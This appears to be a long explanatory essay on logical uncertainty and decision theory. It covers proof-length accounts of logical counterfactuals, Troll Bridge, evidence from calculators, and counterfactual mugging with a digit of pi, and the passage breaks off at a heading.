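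The Riemann hypothesis is about the same zeros. Apart from some trivial ones, they all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they lie exactly on the strip's centre line. *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that by the time of the proof, people had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found every one on the line. Such checks did not convince everyone. J. E. Littlewood, a leading expert on the zeta function, wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false.

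On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, which confirmed what the 12 trillion zeros had suggested.

But the number of confirmations does not explain why Mertens's conjecture failed while the Riemann hypothesis has held so far. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, M(n) stays between −n^(1/2 + ε) and n^(1/2 + ε) once n is large enough. This is only slightly weaker than Mertens's bound of √n, and a table of M(n) up to 10^16 appears to support both equally well. The two differ under the coin-flip model, because a random walk passes √n at some point but stays within the weaker bound once n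 is large enough.

The Gaifman and Cournot conditions, discussed earlier, don't help here because they guarantee certainty about a true generalisation only in the limit. Someone who has checked 10^16 cases can't use them to work out how close to certainty they should be.

### When nobody can find a faster method

In theoretical computer science, much of the evidence consists of failed attempts. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, where the formula joins clauses with "and" and each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps, and researchers have found methods that take roughly 1.31^n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT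 needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the base can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. A stronger version, SETH, is the conjecture that for clauses of up to k variables, the lowest achievable base approaches 2 as k grows.

Nobody could prove either hypothesis, and experiments did not help. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, points out that it is hopeless to test even a finite claim, such as that no circuit of size 2^100 solves 3-SAT on 10,000 variables. Barak suggests comparing the simplest picture of the world in which a conjecture is true with the simplest one in which it is false. The lack of a known algorithm is also some evidence, "but the question is how hard people have tried".

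People seemed to have tried hard to find algorithms that would refute ETH. A much faster algorithm for any of a long list of other problems would also have refuted it, but the failures to find one gave less support than they seemed to, because they were far from independent. The same community used much the same techniques on all these problems, so an idea that everyone had missed for 3-SAT was likely to be missed for the others too.

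Experts have assigned probabilities to claims like these. Ryan Williams gave a 20% probability to P = NP, which would mean that 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Lance Fortnow called this nearly 20% too high in a post on Computational Complexity (2018). Researchers had proved far fewer results about what algorithms can't do than about what they can, but this did not trouble Fortnow, because showing that a problem is easy takes only one algorithm, while showing that it is hard requires ruling out infinitely many.

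Both ETH and SETH turned out to be false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, and more generally k-SAT for any fixed k, faster than ETH allows. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it is a polynomial in n + m multiplied by

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

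The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every positive c it eventually drops below cn. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation on October 16 with no human input.

Here q is the probability that researchers would have missed a fast algorithm if there was one, and in hindsight it was much closer to 1 than most people had assumed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough to show the difference, so the algorithm's advantage exists only in a proof, and nobody could have come across it by noticing that some program ran unusually fast.

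The answer was also within human understanding. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. This suggests that earlier attempts failed more because of where people were looking than because the argument was hard. Decades of failure by one community are good evidence that its usual methods don't work, but weaker evidence that no method does.

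The refutation also affects everything researchers had derived from ETH. One example is the problem of finding k points in a network of n points that are all directly connected to each other. Trying every group of k takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no method does essentially better. As Fortnow stresses in his post, such a consequence can still be true when the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone had given ETH a probability of 90%, and the claim about networks a 50% chance of being true if ETH was false. Their probability for the claim would have been 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, and after October it should have dropped to 50%. Their evidence for the claim would then have to be people's failure to find a faster method for that problem in particular.

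## Can proof length say what would follow if a mathematical fact were different?

Complexity theorists spent more than twenty years working out what would follow if ETH were true. They proved that if ETH is true, no method of finding k connected points in a network is much faster than trying every group of k points. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 also made it a theorem that if ETH is true, there is a much faster method, because in classical logic "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. But only the first theorem sensibly answers what ETH would imply. An agent weighing its options has the same difficulty, because for every option it rejects, the statement that its program outputs that option is false. In the five-and-ten problem, a true but useless conditional of this kind led an agent to take the smaller bill.

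A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, compare "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" with "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised." On the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both are true because squaring the circle is impossible. Timothy Williamson defends this result because it keeps the logic strong, but most people would call the first conditional false.

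Daniel Nolan and others added impossible worlds to the usual possible ones so that a conditional with an impossible antecedent can be false. Huang and Wen divide the impossible worlds further. If we suppose that gold had atomic number 50, we can reason classically and conclude that gold would still be a metal. But a supposition that contradicts logic itself leads to worlds where truth values are arbitrary, so φ can be true while "φ or ψ" is false. A false statement of arithmetic, taken together with the axioms, is a supposition of this second kind. Their system therefore allows some conditionals that start from such a statement to be false, but an agent can hardly use it to find out which.

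Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe what an agent would need by using a game between two copies of a deterministic program. Each copy can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that defects should be able to work out that if it had cooperated, its copy would have too, and each would have got 2. Supposing that it cooperated therefore has to change the copy's output as well, without changing unrelated mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to formalise this.

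### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed that proof length could separate the sensible consequences from the silly ones. According to his conjecture, ψ is a legitimate consequence of φ if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ".

The idea is that proving an absurd consequence of a statement usually requires first proving that the statement is false, which makes the proof longer. Let φ be "3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm" and ψ be "P = NP". The proof that φ implies ψ is short, because every problem in NP can be quickly translated into 3-SAT. But proving that φ implies P ≠ NP would require proving that φ is false, which nobody has done.

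Garrabrant deliberately left three terms undefined:

- **Legitimate consequence.** A definition would itself solve many open problems about decisions and logical uncertainty, so the conjecture relies on people's intuitions about particular cases.
- **Much shorter.** Garrabrant suggested reading this as "half as long" for the time being. One could say instead that some computable function gives the required gap, but then no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture, since a defender could always choose a function that demands a larger gap.
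- **Shortest proof.** The conjecture names no formal system. Otherwise a critic could pick a weak system that misses the very proof that makes us reject a consequence.

The condition is also only meant to be sufficient. If 52 × 63 were 3,126 (it is 3,276), it seems 51 × 63 would be 63 less, or 3,063. But checking that 51 × 63 is really 3,213 takes about as long as subtracting 63, so neither proof is much shorter and the conjecture doesn't apply to this case.

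Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong, but they could not find a good counterexample. They began calling it the Trolljecture.

### An agent whose choice seems to break arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat, who also found the untrollable prior, soon produced a counterexample. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version:

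```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

No ordinary computer could run these programs, because they ask what PA can prove without any limit on the length of the proof. PA can still reason about their definitions. Anyone who believes that PA is consistent will expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0. In slightly simplified form, the argument inside PA is:

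1. Suppose A() = 1. By the definition of A, PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
2. Whenever PA proves something, it also proves that it does. So PA proves that the agent's search succeeds, and therefore proves A() = 1.
3. From these two results, PA proves U() = 10.
4. When A() = 1, the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent, and U() = 0.

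PA does not prove that if A() = 1, then U() = 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, A() would be 1 and U() would be 0. To prove that action 1 yields 10, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do by Gödel's theorem. The search fails, so the agent takes action 2 and U() = 5.

For the same reason, PA cannot prove that A() = 1 implies U() ≠ 0. If we count a missing proof as infinitely long, the conjecture makes both U() = 0 and the inconsistency of PA legitimate consequences of A() = 1. The second would mean that the agent could make PA inconsistent by choosing action 1.

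Someone who knows only what PA proves has no right to assume that PA is consistent, so they should be unsure whether action 1 would pay 10 or 0. The conjecture makes them certain of 0, so this limit on their knowledge does not justify the verdict.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the mistake to the first step, which reasons from the action back to the successful search that must have caused it. This inference is valid, but it is the wrong way to work out what an action would lead to. Pearl's method for physical causes cuts the links between an action and its normal causes. If we did that here, we would learn nothing from the action about the search or PA, and action 1 would yield 10. But nobody knows how to cut a link between two mathematical facts.

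The example also works if the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, so it doesn't depend on comparing a proof with no proof at all. The misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short, because n appears in it only as a number, and writing that number takes about log n digits. PA can now also prove that if A() = 1, then U() = 10, by tracing the whole search and showing that A() is 2. But that proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. By choosing a large enough n, we can make the misleading proof shorter than this one by any factor we like.

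### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's example is now better known as the story in *Troll Bridge*. A traveller can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the traveller crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. A traveller that acts only on proofs has some excuse for avoiding the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is sound. It is harder to excuse a traveller that weighs probabilities, but it avoids the bridge too.

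Suppose this traveller is certain of whatever PA proves. It also follows the chicken rule described earlier, so it crosses at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it crosses only if it expects a higher payoff from crossing the bridge than from the stream. The troll blows up the bridge only if the traveller crosses because of the chicken rule. Let Q be the statement "if the traveller crosses, the payoff is −10". If PA proves Q, the traveller is certain that crossing is worse, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q.

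The traveller therefore stays off the bridge, even though crossing because it expected a good payoff would have been safe. It would stay off even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points on each trip, and then stop when it finds the proof.

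One reader thought it was sane to reason that if I cross, I must have proved that my logic is consistent, which means that it isn't, so I should not cross. The reply in the discussion compares this to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move through circular reasoning, because the move looks mad only if the player already avoids it.

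Playing chicken was supposed to protect agents from spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge it makes one possible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that Eisenstat used Troll Bridge to argue for judging actions by some kind of counterfactual instead of by conditional probability. That requires an account of counterfactuals, which proof length was supposed to provide.

### Scoring what follows from inconsistent premises

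Patrick LaVictoire revived the conjecture after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. Where Garrabrant had compared proofs of two conditionals in PA, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* adds the false supposition to the axioms, along with any background facts we want to keep, and looks at what follows quickly. Let S be the resulting list of axioms, and let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The score of φ is

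ν_S(φ) = d_S(not φ) / (d_S(φ) + d_S(not φ)).

If S proves φ and does not refute it, the score is 1. If S is inconsistent, it proves both φ and its negation, but one proof may be much shorter than the other. For example, if φ can be proved in 100 lines and proving its negation takes 9,900, the score of φ is 0.99.

In Eisenstat's example, S consists of PA, the axiom "PA is consistent" and the supposition A() = 1. S is inconsistent, because the consistency of PA implies that the agent takes action 2. But U() = 10 follows from the definition of U in a few lines. The proof of U() = 0 is longer, because it has to establish Gödel's theorem, use it to show that A() = 2, and then derive U() = 0 from the contradiction. So U() = 10 scores close to 1 and U() = 0 scores close to 0, as they should.

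The revived conjecture generalises this by adding axioms to PA, first that PA is consistent, then that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. With enough of these axioms, the payoffs with high scores should be the ones the agent would really have received. LaVictoire meant this as a standard for an outside observer and made no claim about agents that use the scores to choose. A comment on the post shows that two payoffs cannot both score much above 2/3 if there is a short proof that they differ.

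The scores are less informative when the supposition is easy to refute. If S leads to a contradiction in N lines, any statement follows in one more line, so every score lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), or between 0.2 and 0.8 when N = 3. This seems right for "1 + 1 = 3", since it is hard to imagine what mathematics would then be like, while a mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. However, the early set theorists reasoned sensibly for years before Bertrand Russell noticed that their axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines, and the scores can't explain how they did so.

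The scores also depend on what we count as an axiom. As another comment points out, mathematicians speed up their work by treating proved theorems as axioms. Suppose U() = 10 takes 5 lines to prove and the contradiction takes 1,000, which gives a score of about 0.995. If adding Gödel's theorem to the axioms cut the proof of the contradiction to 15 lines, the score would fall to 0.75, even though the agent and its payoffs would be the same.

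The scores also don't always behave like probabilities. Suppose S leads to a contradiction in N lines, φ has a proof of N/2 lines, and an unrelated statement θ has a proof of N/3 lines. Then φ scores about 2/3, "φ and θ" scores about 6/11, and "φ and not θ" scores at least 1/4. If these were probabilities, the last two would add up to the first, because they cover the only two ways φ can be true. Instead they add up to at least 0.79.

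Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the revived conjecture too. Strictly speaking, it applies to a stronger version whose extra axioms guarantee that everything PA proves is true, but LaVictoire acknowledges in the post that the revived conjecture fails. Let X be the statement "the googol-th digit of pi is a 7", and assume that no proof shorter than some length L decides it. Action a is a bet that pays 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Action b pays 5 regardless. The agent takes a only if it finds a proof in PA, shorter than L, that a would pay 10. It finds none, so it takes b and gets 5.

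If the digit is not a 7, the bet would have paid nothing. Now suppose that A() = a. By the agent's definition, PA then has a proof that if A() = a, then U() = 10. Everything PA proves is true, so U() = 10. This derivation takes a few lines whether X is true, false or undecidable. There is apparently no short derivation of U() = 0, because it would require refuting X or tracing the agent's long search. The score is therefore close to 1 for both U() = 10 and X, which wrongly implies that betting on a remote digit of pi would make it a 7.

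The argument again reasons backward from the action to the proof that must have prompted it. One commenter still had some faith in the conjecture, because a limited amount of backward reasoning seems necessary. To suppose that a program cooperates, we could replace every copy of its code with the answer "cooperate". This works for Soares and Fallenstein's identical twins, but not for an opponent with different code that checks the same mathematical facts. It seems we can learn what that opponent would do only by reasoning from the program's choice back to those facts, and from there to the opponent's choice. A good account of logical counterfactuals would have to allow this inference and block the one about pi.

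### Which laws of probability survive?

*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build proof length into a logical inductor. An ordinary inductor's conditional probabilities are ratios of prices. If the condition is false, its price may become tiny long before anyone refutes it, and traders can then distort the ratio with very little money. The post also argues that people don't reason this way. To judge what a lumber shortage in Estonia would do to the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and ask what happens next, rather than dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the shortage.

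So the new market sets a separate price for each statement under each supposition. To settle the bets, it needs a value for φ in the imaginary world where A is true, even if A is false. The natural candidate is

(length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

If A leads to a contradiction in 1,000 lines, and A together with φ does so in 50, the value of φ is 0.05. But if φ has nothing to do with A, adding either φ or its negation may not help at all, and both get a value of 1. The post therefore treats the ratio as an upper limit, with some adjustments, and adds four laws of probability:

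- A itself has value 1.
- The values of a statement and its negation add up to 1.
- Statements that truth tables show to be equivalent given A have the same value.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The last condition reflects the fact that someone who has refuted both φ and ψ can combine the two refutations to refute "φ or ψ". The post leaves open whether values that meet all these conditions always exist.

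The values are guaranteed to satisfy the addition rule for mutually exclusive statements only for a statement and its negation. They can also break the rule that a consequence of φ is at least as probable as φ, because a simple statement may be easier to refute than a complicated one that implies it.

The post uses an example to show that such values need not be probabilities. Exactly one of four events happens, and each event gets a value of 1/2, as does each statement that one of a given two or three events happens. These values are compatible with the four laws. For instance, "one of the first three happens" is the negation of "the fourth happens", and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

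Now suppose the market's prices must be real probabilities. There are four statements of the form "one of these three events happens", and each event appears in three of them, so their prices must add up to $3, but their values add up to only $2. A trader who sells one share of each gains a dollar whatever the individual prices are, and can do it again the next day. The market can avoid unlimited losses only if its prices don't have to follow the addition rule.

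That is a serious problem for an agent that has to choose, because expected payoffs make sense only if the weights on the possible outcomes add up to 1. With the values in this example, an action that pays $10 in all four cases would seem to be worth 4 × 1/2 × $10 = $20.

Another approach is to follow Pearl's method more closely and arrange mathematical facts in a causal order, so that a supposition about one fact can affect only the facts after it. But it is unclear what would determine whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* points out that no such order would be possible if even two sentences were each a legitimate consequence of the other, but supposing one led to a different imaginary world from supposing the other.

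*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* (Bunthut, 2020) proposes cutting proofs instead. It treats statements as points and draws a line between any two connected by a single step of inference, so a proof is a path from the axioms to a theorem. To suppose that a fact is different, we would block enough points to cut off every path to it, then see what follows from the altered statements. A reasoner could no longer refute the supposition by thinking longer, because the paths to the refutation would be gone. But Bunthut could not find a general rule for choosing which points to block, and describes the method as not yet workable.

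## What does an agent learn from a calculator's display?

Most people who want the product of two large numbers read it off a screen and never see a proof. To work out what they learn this way, take a complicated formula Q whose value is a whole number, and ask whether that number is even. Nobody can evaluate Q by hand, and nothing about it favours either answer, so "Q is even" starts with a probability of 1/2. A calculator that gets the parity right 99% of the time now displays "even". By Bayes' rule,

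P(Q is even, given the display "even") = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

The display is 99 times as likely if Q is even as if Q is odd, so it raises the odds that Q is even from 1:1 to 99:1.

How much a second calculator helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. If they are, another "even" multiplies the odds by 99 again, to 9,801 to 1, while an "odd" cancels the first reading and returns the probability to 1/2. If all the errors instead come from a fault in a design that both calculators share, the second calculator will repeat the first one's answer, right or wrong, and the odds stay at 99 to 1.

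A mixture of the two kinds of error is more realistic. Suppose the design gives the wrong parity for 0.5% of formulas, and independent random glitches in each reading bring the total error rate to 1%. A second "even" then raises the odds to about 198 to 1. Further readings can't raise them above 199 to 1, because repeating the calculation makes the agent more certain of what the design computes but can't show whether the design is right.

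A display that shows the full answer is stronger evidence than one that shows only whether it is odd or even, because there are many ways to get a number wrong. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes three slightly unreliable calculators working on 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. Suppose each is right 99% of the time, and an error is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 wrong numbers. If the two answers started out equally probable, the readings favour 56,088 by 99,000 to 1, since two calculators would rarely make the same mistake. If the displays showed only "even" or "odd", two readings of "even" and one of "odd" would favour "even" by only 99 to 1.

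### Why a coherent agent learns nothing about Q

These calculations don't work for a coherent agent. Whether Q is even is a logical fact, so if it is even, an agent who accepts PA is certain of it before looking at the calculator. The display "even" leaves the probability at 1. The display "odd" does too, because

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0) = 1,

and the agent concludes that the calculator has made a mistake. It can learn about the machine this way, but not about Q.

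A reasoner who is to learn about Q needs weaker rules, such as a prior that respects truth tables but not every theorem of arithmetic. It can then divide its belief among four combinations:

| | Display "even" | Display "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Q is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

One of the two rows is mathematically impossible, but the reasoner doesn't know which. Seeing "even" rules out the right-hand column, and 99% of the remaining probability is in the top row.

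### Two calculators working on the same sum

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both computing 678 × 987. Someone unsure whether the answer is 669186 or 669168 can look at the calculator in Mongolia and immediately say what the one on Neptune shows.

Sealed envelopes can produce the same effect. If someone writes the same number on two slips of paper and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus in sealed envelopes, whoever opens the first envelope knows what is in the second. No signal has to pass between the planets, because the slips have a common cause on Earth. In Pearl's causal graphs, events that don't influence each other can carry information about each other through a common cause. This connection disappears once you know all their causes, so someone who watched the slips being filled in learns nothing about the Venus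 envelope by opening the Mars one.

The calculators don't fit this pattern. You could know the complete physical state of both machines when they started and still be unsure what they would display, because you hadn't done the multiplication. You could still learn about one display by seeing the other. The rules for causal graphs imply that the displays share a factor you haven't observed. You have observed everything physical, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the value of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display.

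The parity calculators show how this node works. Before you have seen either display, the chance that the second will show "even" is 50%. After the first shows "even", it is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%. But if you already know that Q is even, the chance is 99% whatever the first one shows. Knowing the logical fact makes the displays independent, just as knowing a common cause would. A coherent agent always knows the fact, so it is uncertain only about the machines' glitches, which are unrelated.

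An ordinary person can reach the same position with a little thinking. The last digits of 678 and 987 are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6. That rules out 669168, so someone who has noticed this no longer needs the display in Mongolia to choose between the two answers.

In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares put the agent's own decision in a node of this kind, but the agent supposes a value for the node instead of observing one. If a machine on Neptune runs your decision procedure on your problem, and you see that it chose the second of two options, you can infer that the procedure rated that option higher. If you only suppose that the procedure outputs the second option, you should conclude that the machine chooses it too, but not that it is the better choice, because then every option would look best while you were considering it.

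### What to write where the display was different

Calculators also raise a puzzle about situations that you imagine but don't observe. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov, whose idea was behind the chicken rule, published a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation. You are taking a test that asks whether Q is even. You type Q into the 99% reliable calculator, see "even", and write "even" on your sheet. Then Omega appears, an all-powerful and trustworthy being common in such puzzles. It asks you to consider the same occasion, with the same formula, except that the calculator showed "odd" because of a random error or the lack of one. You must decide what Omega will write on the test sheet in that situation. Omega predicts what you would order after seeing "even" and writes that, and your counterpart who sees "odd" has no say.

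Ordering "even" seems natural. You are 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same formula in both cases, so the calculator that showed "odd" was probably wrong.

Updateless reasoning leads to the opposite order. It compares policies using the probabilities in the table, which are the ones you had before looking at the calculator. Whatever you order, you will have written "even" wherever the display was "even".

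- If you order "odd", each sheet matches its own display. The answer is right in the top left and bottom right cells, with a total probability of 49.5% + 49.5% = 99%.
- If you order "even", both sheets say "even". The answer is right only in the top row, with a total probability of 50%.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives the reasoning behind this method. As in functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of every program that must give the same output as its own, including Omega's prediction of your order. Your choice therefore affects the sheet in the "odd" case even though you never end up in that case, and the policy has to do well across all the cases it affects.

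Readers of the puzzle objected that this treats Q as if it could be even in one case and odd in the other, when its parity must be the same in both. If Q is even, the calculator erred where it showed "odd". If Q is odd, it erred where it showed "even". Since you have seen "even", Q is 99 times as likely to be even as odd.

The premise is correct, and the table is consistent with it, since each row holds Q fixed while the display varies. But it doesn't follow that you should order "even". In 100 equally likely runs of the calculation with the same Q, 99 show "even" and one shows "odd" if Q is even, and the numbers are reversed if Q is odd. An order of "even" therefore has a 99% chance of putting the right answer on one sheet, while an order of "odd" has a 1% chance of putting it on 99 sheets. The expected number of correct sheets is 0.99 either way, so the two orders are tied if every sheet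 counts equally.

The better order now depends on whom Omega visits. Suppose it visits every run that shows "even". If Q is even, 99 copies of you give the same order about one sheet, and each can claim 1/99 of the credit. If Q is odd, one copy alone decides for 99 sheets. The value of ordering "even" is 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01, and the value of ordering "odd" is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. Ordering "odd" therefore has the same 99 to 1 advantage as in the updateless calculation.

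Now suppose that Omega visits only one run, picked at random, and applies the order to every run with the opposite display. Only one run gives an order, so the credit isn't divided, and the two policies still tie at an average of 99 correct sheets. If you order whatever your own display shows, all 100 sheets are right 99% of the time and all are wrong 1% of the time. If you let each sheet match its own display, exactly 99 are right every time. One reader preferred the second policy because it carries less risk.

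The way Omega selects the case can also change what you should believe about Q. If Omega was always going to describe a case with the opposite display, you learn nothing new from its visit and should stay 99% sure that Q is even. But if it picked another run at random and found that the display happened to be "odd", you have a second independent reading, which cancels the first and lowers the probability that Q is even to 50%.

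The same reasoning that leads you to order "even" could lead your counterpart, who sees "odd", to order "odd" for your sheet. If Omega carried out both orders, each sheet would have the opposite of what its calculator displayed, and only 1% of the answers would be right.

### Is thinking any different from looking?

Nesov was less interested in which order is right than in why the natural one seems right. He distinguished observational knowledge, which comes from looking at things such as a display, from logical knowledge, which comes from thinking. In your own case, the display is reason enough to write "even", but it apparently stops being a reason when you decide for a case where the display was different. Logical knowledge seems as if it should still apply there, so that if you had proved that Q is even, you could order "even" for any case.

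One reader replied that all knowledge is like knowledge from a display. To decide whether 2 + 2 is even, you might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or check a proof in PA line by line. Either way, you rely on your brain, which is a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes. If a version of you had got a different answer in its head, you would still want its test sheet to show that different answer. Yudkowsky also treats working out a sum in your head or on paper as a physical process, like the calculator's.

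Nesov's own variant supports the reply. In it, you establish that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion uses. In the other case, you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Updateless reasoning still recommends that you order "odd" there, because by the prior, Q is odd in 90% of the cases where the old calculator shows "odd".

Although this seems perverse when your evidence is far better than the old calculator's, that evidence doesn't carry over to the other case. There, Omega works out what you would order if your method had given "even", which it can do whether Q is even or odd. The order is therefore the same either way and carries no information about Q. If Omega instead ran your method in the other case and wrote down the result, that answer would depend on Q and would be wrong only one time in a trillion.

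Even a perfectly reliable method would leave the recommendation unchanged as long as the prior gives "Q is odd" a probability of 1/2. A prior that already excludes "Q is odd" would change it. The puzzle therefore shows a difference between what the agent takes for granted when it compares policies and what it finds out afterwards, not between proofs and displays, since the agent could take either for granted or find it out afterwards.

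A version without mathematics supports the same conclusion. A coin is shaken in a sealed box, and a scanner reports heads or tails with 99% accuracy. The question is what to write in the case where the scanner gave the other report. The coin has already landed, so it is the same in both cases, just as Q is. Nesov agreed that the two versions are alike in every relevant respect. He had used a formula to compare the two kinds of knowledge.

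Part of Nesov's contrast still holds. He answered that you still need some procedure for reasoning about how reliable your methods are, and you simply carry out that procedure. Someone who adds 49.5% to 49.5% to evaluate a policy doesn't first assign a probability to the sum being 99%. They could check it, but the check would itself include unchecked steps. On this view, logical knowledge is whatever a reasoner is currently using without examining it. The same sum can stop being logical knowledge and become an uncertain output when the reasoner starts to wonder whether they added correctly.

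### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

If so much depends on what the prior takes for granted, an updateless agent has to decide how much mathematics its prior should include. Another of Nesov's puzzles, counterfactual mugging, shows what is at stake. In the original version, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money. Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

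0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Updateless reasoning therefore recommends paying.

The logical version replaces the coin with a digit of pi, say the trillionth, which you have never worked out or looked up. Omega tells you that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay when told "even".

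If your prior gives each parity a probability of 1/2, the calculation is the same as before and favors paying. But this digit could not have been odd, unlike a tossed coin, which could have landed heads. Anyone who refuses can point out that there was never any chance of receiving the $10,000, and that a policy of paying costs exactly $100 in every possible world.

But a policy applies to more than one digit. Suppose Omega makes the same offer for 100 different digits, half of them even and half odd. Someone who always pays receives 50 × $10,000 and hands over 50 × $100, gaining $495,000. Someone who believes Omega each time and then refuses gets nothing, because Omega predicts the refusals. The payer does much better over the whole class of questions, and MacFie also judges methods of guessing digits over a whole class of questions.

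An agent that knew all the digits from the start would do even better. For the 50 even digits, it would refuse to pay and lose nothing. For the odd digits, it would commit to paying if told "even". It would never have to pay, because Omega is truthful and never calls an odd digit even, and it would earn the full $500,000. So knowing more mathematics doesn't hurt an agent that fixes its policy afterwards. An agent does worse when it starts out ignorant of the digit, learns it from Omega, and then chooses as if it had always known it.

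That still leaves open when an agent with limited time should stop calculating and fix its policy. If it commits at once, it will pay. If it first spends an hour computing the digit and finds that it is even, it will refuse. In the coin version, the toss is an obvious dividing line, but no event made the digit even. Only what the agent has worked out changes, and that depends on how fast it thinks and which calculation it happens to do first.

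The offer also requires Omega to predict your behaviour in a case that may be mathematically impossible. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do if told it was even. It could treat you as a program and calculate your output for that input. But if you checked the digit yourself, you would find that it was odd and realise that you were inside a prediction. To prevent this, Omega would have to change the result of your check and of every calculator you might consult. One participant in a discussion of the puzzle saw no principled place for these changes to stop, since the part of your brain that does arithmetic is also a calculator.

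One suggested answer is to change the assumptions instead of the calculators, by adding the false statement about the digit to PA, as with LaVictoire's scores, and seeing which action follows by a short proof. The supposition then applies to every calculation of the digit, whether a machine or the agent does it. But the method has the same weaknesses as other methods based on proof length, so if a short proof settles the digit, there may be no answer to what the agent would have done.

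## When does a physical computation make a mathematical fact easier to prove?

A calculator can show the same digits as a screen that copies answers out of a book, but only the calculator works them out. It is hard to say which physical facts make the difference. MacAskill objected to functional decision theory on the grounds that nothing settles which algorithm a physical process runs, because the answer depends on how we interpret the process's states. A commenter on *The Cacophony Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post about simulated people, proposes settling such questions by comparing the lengths of proofs.

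### Can a pebble simulate a person?

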